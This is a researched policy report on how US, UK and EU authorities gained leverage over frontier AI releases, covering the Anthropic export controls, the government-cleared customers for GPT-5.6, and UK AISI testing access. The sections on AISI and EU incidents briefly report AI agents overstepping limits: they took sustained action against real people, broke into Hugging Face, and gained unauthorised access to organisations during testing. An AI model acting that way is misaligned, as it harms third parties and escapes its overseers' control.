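| A common industry standard | Talks with officials over the executive order since about late April | Tests and tools for the government to use on other developers' models |

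The government already had early access to Anthropic's models before the export-control order. Anthropic had been testing with US agencies for nearly two years, and the June executive order was already signed, so the company would probably have agreed to much of the first commitment anyway. The computing power, extra staff and advance access to threat reports look more like concessions. But none of them appears in the three undertakings as Reuters summarised them, and Anthropic may have offered them freely, either to repair the relationship or because better-equipped government testers are less likely to overreact to a minor jailbreak.

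The company had other reasons to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors would worry that the government could switch off its products at will. Only the negotiators know what officials asked for during the talks, what Anthropic had planned to offer before 12 June, and whether the controls would have ended without the extra promises. Anthropic has not said how much computing power it promised, so outsiders can't judge how costly that concession was.

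The letters show that the terms of cooperation changed. Anthropic could have left its 2024 agreement with the testing centre without a formal penalty. After 30 June, breaching the undertakings in Lutnick's letter could bring back controls that had already taken its best models off the market. Officials therefore have leverage over Anthropic's next releases even if they never send another letter. One person familiar with the matter told Axios in June that companies "will not screw with the White House".

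Early testing had not protected Anthropic, however. The company gave the government access to Fable's safeguards for weeks, announced the launch date and heard no objection. It still lost the model three days after launch, when officials demanded on 12 June that it withdraw the model immediately. A developer that opens its models to government testers hoping to avoid a suspension can't count on their approval if other officials later change their minds. Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. The settlement gave the government more to assess but did not add protection against favouritism.

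## GPT-5.6: customers cleared by the government

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, then its strongest model, to about 20 customers whose names it had first given to the government. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Nobody has reported that they cited any legal authority, whereas the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline two weeks earlier. OpenAI opened the model to everyone 13 days after the launch. A White House official then denied that OpenAI had ever needed permission.

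### How the exchange of names worked

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the number to about 20.

An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke on 24 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

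OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback from the government, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers more vaguely to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean OpenAI only notified officials. Altman was blunter on X, writing that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted by teiss, a cybersecurity news site.

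It is unclear whether officials rejected any names, or on what grounds. The best evidence that they formally cleared customers is the government's index of records withheld from Protect Democracy. The earliest message in the index that names cleared partners is dated 25 June. That date fits the GPT-5.6 preview, but the Commerce Department was also clearing users of Mythos 5 that week.

OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and defenders. It said it had agreed to the limit because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That explanation makes most sense if OpenAI believed refusing would have delayed the wider release longer.

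### What the tests showed

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its risk rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model rated "High" removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. A "Critical" model can build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, the cheaper Terra and the small, fast Luna) as High but not Critical.

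OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the main test for the Critical level. Engineers had Sol work for days on widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers, and checked its findings separately. Sol found credible memory flaws and built some components of an attack, but never a complete one. Its main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing.

Two outside testers, UK AISI and the security company Irregular, compared Sol with GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale:

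| Test | Tester | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking challenges | UK AISI | 85% | 95% |
| 32-step attack on a company network, completed | UK AISI | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| Better-protected network, reached step 21 of 23 | UK AISI | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| New flaws in current products (FrontierCyber) | Irregular | 11 of 205 tasks | 19 of 197 tasks |

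The results on the first network suggest a large improvement, although ten attempts per model is a small sample. Irregular judged Sol equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5 at attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found.

These results support a short, staged release. Sol was probably better at hacking than anything OpenAI had sold to the public, and the company planned to have people spend two more weeks trying to break its safeguards. The case for limiting Luna is much weaker, because it scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges. Still, Axios reported that the government had asked for limits on all three versions.

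Clearing customers by name can also improve security. A developer can check that a customer is a real company, but an intelligence agency may know that the company works for a foreign military. Officials had recently raised such a suspicion about a telecoms company with access to Mythos. To deal with that risk, officials need to be able to object to particular customers, but they don't need to approve every name or limit the number to about 20.

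### How the limit ended

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch that night and released all three versions on 9 July.

A White House official disputed that account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing under its testing scheme.

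This describes the order correctly but doesn't explain why OpenAI kept a finished model from nearly all its customers against its stated preference. OpenAI had said in June that the government supported its plans for a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. By waiting to hear whether officials had concerns, OpenAI was in practice waiting for their consent.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

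On 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse the June order had called for. Companies, infrastructure operators and the government use it to find, rank and patch software flaws with AI. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

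Three days later CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would do much more, putting the White House in charge of "greenlighting" which companies could use new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* attributes this to a person familiar with the matter. The government would reportedly have to explicitly approve the partners for future launches through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak.

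Public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't support the first claim. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) told clients that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse was separate from the framework for early access to models. A September legal alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. CNBC's source may have known of an unannounced plan, or may have confused two programmes that came from the same order.

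The claim about partner lists has better support, because the clearance messages in the government's index continue until 17 September. The White House's denial doesn't directly contradict those messages. The official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases by private companies, but officials could clear a list of early users and still leave the general release to the developer. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that control over partner lists would give the government de facto authority over the distribution of frontier models. This is true only of models that developers release to partners first, because a developer that skips the partner stage has no list to submit.

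#### Launches since July

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September and was the first to cross the company's own Critical threshold for hacking, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Only a small group of trusted testers got access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

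It is unclear whether officials cleared Astra's first users. By September the government had its framework and could have finished its review before the launch. That might explain why a Critical model was due for wide release sooner than the less dangerous GPT-5.6 had been.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November and gave paying users access the same day (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A public limit of about 20 government-approved customers has therefore not become OpenAI's normal practice. It is still unclear from the launch whether officials influence releases, since they could have tested the models or asked for changes beforehand.

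### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company for help and argue for what they want, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats against a company to suppress speech. The Supreme Court has made this distinction in two cases that don't involve AI.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked him for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. Police visited to ask what he had done about the books, and he stopped selling them. The state argued that the commission had only given advice and could not punish anyone. The Court looked at how the system worked in practice and held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because people don't lightly ignore thinly veiled threats of prosecution. The Court also objected that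 the commission gave no hearing and that no judge supervised its decisions.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a plaintiff has a valid claim if an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, but no single factor is decisive. The Court ruled only that the NRA's allegations, if true, were enough for its lawsuit to continue.

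The public evidence about GPT-5.6 favours the government on wording and consequences. OpenAI called the government's approach a request and its own compliance voluntary, and no account quotes a threat. Axios's source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of that order can't explain all of its cooperation.

The other two factors look worse for the government. Neither White House office could license a model or fine its developer, but the Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute anyone either. Lutnick did have power over developers, and when he spoke to Altman, his export controls had kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 12 days. Axios had also reported in May that developers recognised a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps", so OpenAI could see the risk without anyone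 mentioning it.

A judge could reasonably find an implied threat on these facts, but the case is weaker than *Bantam Books* or *Vullo*, which had evidence or a specific allegation of the consequences officials had described. The messages between OpenAI and the White House would probably settle the question. Evidence that another developer had refused a similar request without suffering for it would help the government.

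#### Is releasing a model protected speech?

Even if OpenAI could prove coercion, both cases protect only speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. A developer could cite the rulings on computer code and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive. The developer could argue that training a model to answer in a particular way involves similar choices. Customers could add that they have their own right to receive the answers.

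The opposing argument is that no person writes or selects a model's answers before a user sees them. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Models like GPT-5.6 also carry out tasks, and the government can ban acts such as breaking into a computer even if the model writes text to do them.

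The officials' purpose is another obstacle. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for promoting guns, and Rhode Island objected to the books' content. Officials apparently limited GPT-5.6 because of its hacking capabilities, not the views expressed in its output. OpenAI could reply that hacking instructions are also information, so the limit was based on content. If a court agreed, the lack of published criteria or an appeal would become a serious legal problem, because the Supreme Court in *Bantam Books* was highly suspicious of informal restraints before publication.

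An excluded customer could try to sue instead. The publishers in *Bantam Books* did so even though the officials had pressured their distributor rather than them. But in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure had caused their injuries. A company left off the GPT-5.6 list would have to show that officials had excluded it, and OpenAI might never have proposed its name.

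Challengers would have even weaker grounds outside free-speech law. Courts usually review agency decisions only if they are final and have legal consequences, and a request from a White House office formally has no legal consequences. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech could ask a judge to strike down an export-control letter, but OpenAI lost the freedom to choose its launch customers without receiving any such order.

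### The charge of informal licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Roytburg and Nolan quote both. Ball's description covers both the export controls on Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6. Iwry commented before the OpenAI launch, and his description fits the Anthropic case better, since officials apparently used no legal power to limit GPT-5.6.

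Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Some of Trump's allies objected too. David Sacks warned that the country was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target".

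Officials reply that developers volunteer for testing and make their own release decisions. They can point to the short delay, the lack of a published penalty for refusing and the availability of GPT-6.2 on launch day. A source also told Axios that the government had stepped in because of the model's capability and had not suddenly become stricter.

"Licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, though the word is too strong if it implies that every frontier model now needs government consent. OpenAI waited for officials to clear its first customers and gave up the broad launch it wanted, even though no law prevented one. A formal licensing law could be stricter, but it would normally give applicants a deadline, written reasons and a way to appeal, none of which OpenAI had on record.

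### Whom a customer list can favour

When OpenAI proposes names for a list like the one for GPT-5.6, its largest or closest customers have an advantage. Officials then give feedback, which favours companies they already know, such as government contractors. OpenAI loses revenue when a good customer is left out, but officials lose nothing and may be blamed if they approve a bad one, so they have reason to prefer big, familiar companies.

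Early access to Terra could be an advantage even for companies with no interest in hacking. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Suppose two software companies each spend $100,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and could do the same work with Terra. If only one of them is on the list, it saves $50,000 a day, or $650,000 over the 13 days. Its competitor keeps paying the old price because of a limit that officials justified by GPT-5.6's hacking ability. The difference would grow if the preview were longer or if the same companies got access first every time.

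The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls trusted-partner membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies that want it have a reason to lobby officials and avoid criticising them, even if nobody asks for a favour. Rivals can't easily tell whether lobbying works. OpenAI had named none of its roughly 20 GPT-5.6 customers when AsiaOne carried the Associated Press's report of the launch. The trusted partners' names will also stay undisclosed under the framework finished in August, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank.

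Keeping early users' names secret may protect them from hackers who want to steal their access to a restricted model. The GPT-5.6 customers largely stopped needing that protection on 9 July, when anyone could use the model. Publishing their names then would have let competitors check whether officials had favoured particular companies, with little risk to security.

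## The UK AI Security Institute and the US request to test first

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit which customers got a new model. By September it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had examined them. AISI publishes more about unreleased American models than the US government does, but it has no legal right to see them.

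### Testing by invitation

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park where developers and governments agreed on testing new models. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no power to license models or fine developers.

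The promises made at Bletchley took time to produce results. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic gave it early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. By 2025 the institute was regularly getting access before release, but sometimes only shortly before, and it had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each developer could decide which models to submit and for how long, and the institute had to accept that decision.

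### What the institute learns from early access

The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 began with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests one skill, so the institute also used the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used to test GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

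The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with more money might have got further. It failed a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems. The failure is therefore weak evidence of its skill with industrial machinery.

The newer version that Anthropic gave its partners passed both simulations and completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The rise from three to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

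Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so the institute couldn't have bought access as an ordinary customer. Without Anthropic's cooperation, British officials would have had to rely on the company's own figures, which critics such as Bruce Schneier distrusted.

Early in December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. It had built the network after consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the 32-step network, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

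GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but that a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching the network. The result is still alarming, and Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

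The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on public sale, but with its safeguards on. If a developer stops cooperating, a tester therefore loses its few weeks' head start and can test only the public version.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, on 1 September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had not given the model to the institute for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. American testing organisations did get access. The *Financial Times* broke the story, and by 9 September it had prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among US developers, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).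 Some in Britain worried that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

The Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

Nobody had yet reported a White House request, but Anthropic's launch announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. Anthropic had therefore left out foreign organisations in general, not just the British institute.

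Anthropic may have made this decision without any request about Britain. In June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, and Lutnick warned in his letter lifting the controls that they could return. A company in that position might well wait for American approval before giving a more capable hacking model to a foreign government.

US officials may also have asked privately before 1 September. A senior administration official later told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Either US officials had already finished reviewing Astra or they weren't applying the policy to every developer.

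In August the institute also reported a serious accident of its own, in which AI agents in one of its hacking tests used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most testing only at the end of September, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This could have made Anthropic hesitate to hand over a hacking model with relaxed safeguards, but it doesn't fully explain the decision, since OpenAI submitted a model with "critical" hacking abilities during the pause.

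### The US-first request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request's existence is therefore fairly well established, but its text is not public and its date is unclear.

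It is less clear how the companies responded. Two days before the story appeared, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treats Anthropic's launch as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. Politico, however, reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

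If Anthropic withheld Opus 5.5, the request is a likely reason. Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence of compliance, because Anthropic released it more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. There is even less evidence about OpenAI, which had cooperated with the institute earlier that month.

#### Should the United States go first?

The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The developers are American companies, and the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared their models with partners.

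The second is the argument for giving defenders a head start, applied here to American government networks, and it has some force. But testing in London doesn't stop an American agency from patching its systems at the same time. The argument works only if giving the British testers access creates a real risk of theft, leaks or accidents. The August incident would have been a better reason for caution than the developers' nationality, and it would have justified asking for proof of better security before sharing the most dangerous models.

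Testing second can also leave the British with very little time. Suppose a developer sets aside 35 days for outside testing before it gives a model to anyone else. If the American and British testers work in parallel, both can have all 35 days. If the British have to wait while the US government takes the 30 days allowed under the June executive order, they get five. A developer in a close race may not want to add time for a foreign tester, so a request that only concerns the order of testing can in practice end British pre-release testing.

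Britain needs its own test results partly because it has networks to protect. Ministers can use the results to decide which hospitals or departments need help first, and they can't assume that the US government will share everything it finds. The public also benefits, since the American centre publishes little about unreleased American models. The two bodies sometimes work together, but the joint assessment that NIST published in July was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

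### The reversal in October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) said American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

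Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue and said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access. The *Telegraph* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

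He had good reason to be cautious, since neither government appears to have published any terms. It isn't clear whether the two countries now test in parallel or the Americans still go first but finish sooner. The White House could also make the same request for the next model.

The Zero Energy results are good evidence that OpenAI is cooperating. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra five weeks after the reversal, and the institute tested it with its cyber safeguards disabled, which would have been hard without the company's help. But the results were published two weeks after the launch, so they don't establish that the institute had the model beforehand.

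There is less evidence about Anthropic. The institute wrote in the same post that it expected to test models from other developers "in the future". The range is new, so the institute may simply have started with OpenAI. As of early December, the main evidence that Anthropic has resumed submitting models before release is the British government's statement that access continues.

### What Britain can offer or threaten

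The best thing the institute can offer developers is useful testing. It has several times the funding and staff of its American counterpart, and its testers have found jailbreaks that developers then fixed. A good result from a foreign government also helps a developer more than the developer's own assurances do, particularly with customers outside the United States.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AI companies independent evaluation by the institute and opened its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If several governments accepted the institute's results, a developer could satisfy them all with one set of tests, which would make the institute harder to ignore. Burnham also plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement letting independent experts check how developers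 manage risks. The latest budget adds £500 million, but this also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The institute had just shown why a government might want its advice. In a letter to Burnham, which he asked it to publish, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A tester with regular access to frontier models can give such a warning with some authority. If it lost access for a year, its advice would soon be about obsolete systems.

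Threats would be harder to make because ministers have so far avoided turning the institute into a regulator. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). On the day Narayan confirmed the reversal, the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The lack of binding powers probably makes developers more willing to show the institute unfinished models, but it also lets them refuse without a penalty.

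Parliament could change that by requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, as some other jurisdictions have begun to do. The government could also refuse to buy from developers that skip the institute's tests. Either measure would put pressure on companies that want British customers, but it would also hurt Britain, where banks spent months complaining that they couldn't get Mythos. Neither would have much effect on a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations.

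A British law would be even weaker against the US government. If the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to export a model, Anthropic would face criminal penalties in the US for giving it to the institute, but at worst would lose the much smaller British market if it refused. To guard against such a ban, Britain would need a commitment from the US government as well as from the developers, ideally in writing and with a minimum number of days for British tests.

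## Access required by law in the European Union and China

The law in the European Union and China requires developers to give officials access to their models, whereas the UK AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. EU officials can demand even a model's weights if they state their reasons, but lawyers disagree about whether they can do so before release. Chinese officials test a chatbot before it opens to the public, mostly for politically unacceptable answers.

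### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Until 2 August 2026 it could deal with developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then it has had three powers of increasing severity.

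The European Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information, as its *Article 91* page explains. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

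Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also test the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert, which needs a simple majority of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

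In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules. They let the Commission demand source code, weights, access to the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of what the testers do. American and British testers have to negotiate for each of these. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must check whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer being tested can object to their appointment.

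Finally, under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw it.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales (0.03 × 365), so for a company that earns most of its income from one new model, the maximum fine could cost less than an 18-day suspension like that of Fable 5. The power to remove a model from the EU market may be a stronger threat to a large developer than the fine.

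The AI Office also needs people who can use the access. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### The Code of Practice and the release date

Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

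Signatories must test a systemic-risk model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The Code lets a developer skip the outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The developer chooses and hires the evaluators, so the requirement gives the Commission no access of its own.

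Signatories also write a Model Report that describes the model, its risks, the tests and why they consider it safe enough to release. They must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can meet this deadline with a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, which could be three weeks after the public gets the model.

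None of this gives the Commission a routine right to test a model before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be months before launch. But the developer doesn't have to hand over the model at that point or wait for an answer.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't explicitly allow this, but it doesn't rule it out either. The July regulation supports Stan's reading a little, since it lets the Commission issue an urgent order "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission would need initial evidence that the developer had broken the Act, and there would have to be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The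 power to block a launch gives the Commission some leverage over a developer beforehand, even without a clear right to test the model.

### Five months of talks over Mythos

The European Commission first sought access to a Mythos-class model before it had the power to require it. By early May 2026, the AI Office had held discussions with Anthropic but had not gained access to Mythos. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned that once its powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to its own new hacking-capable model. A developer can evidently use access to gain favour with a regulator, particularly when a rival is refusing to provide it.

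In June Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They also discussed concerns about how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The American export controls of 12 June then cut off all foreign users.

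ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

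The AI Act seems to deserve little credit for ENISA's access to the model. Anthropic agreed in principle two months before the Commission's powers began, and nobody has reported a formal demand under Article 92. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the company, but so may pressure from the European Parliament or the wish to help defenders. ENISA also got the model as a defensive user, not as a regulator checking whether Anthropic obeys the law.

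The Act also gives the Commission less leverage over a model that a developer keeps out of Europe, because most of the duties apply only to models on the EU market. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, so Anthropic could argue that those duties did not yet apply. A strict regulator could even give a developer a reason to leave European hospitals and banks off its first list of users.

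The Commission seems to want access to depend less on individual negotiations. Its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI aims for "structured mechanisms for secure access", in the words of the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A secure testing platform is due by the end of 2026.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The first big test of the Commission's powers concerns accidents inside laboratories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked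 how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

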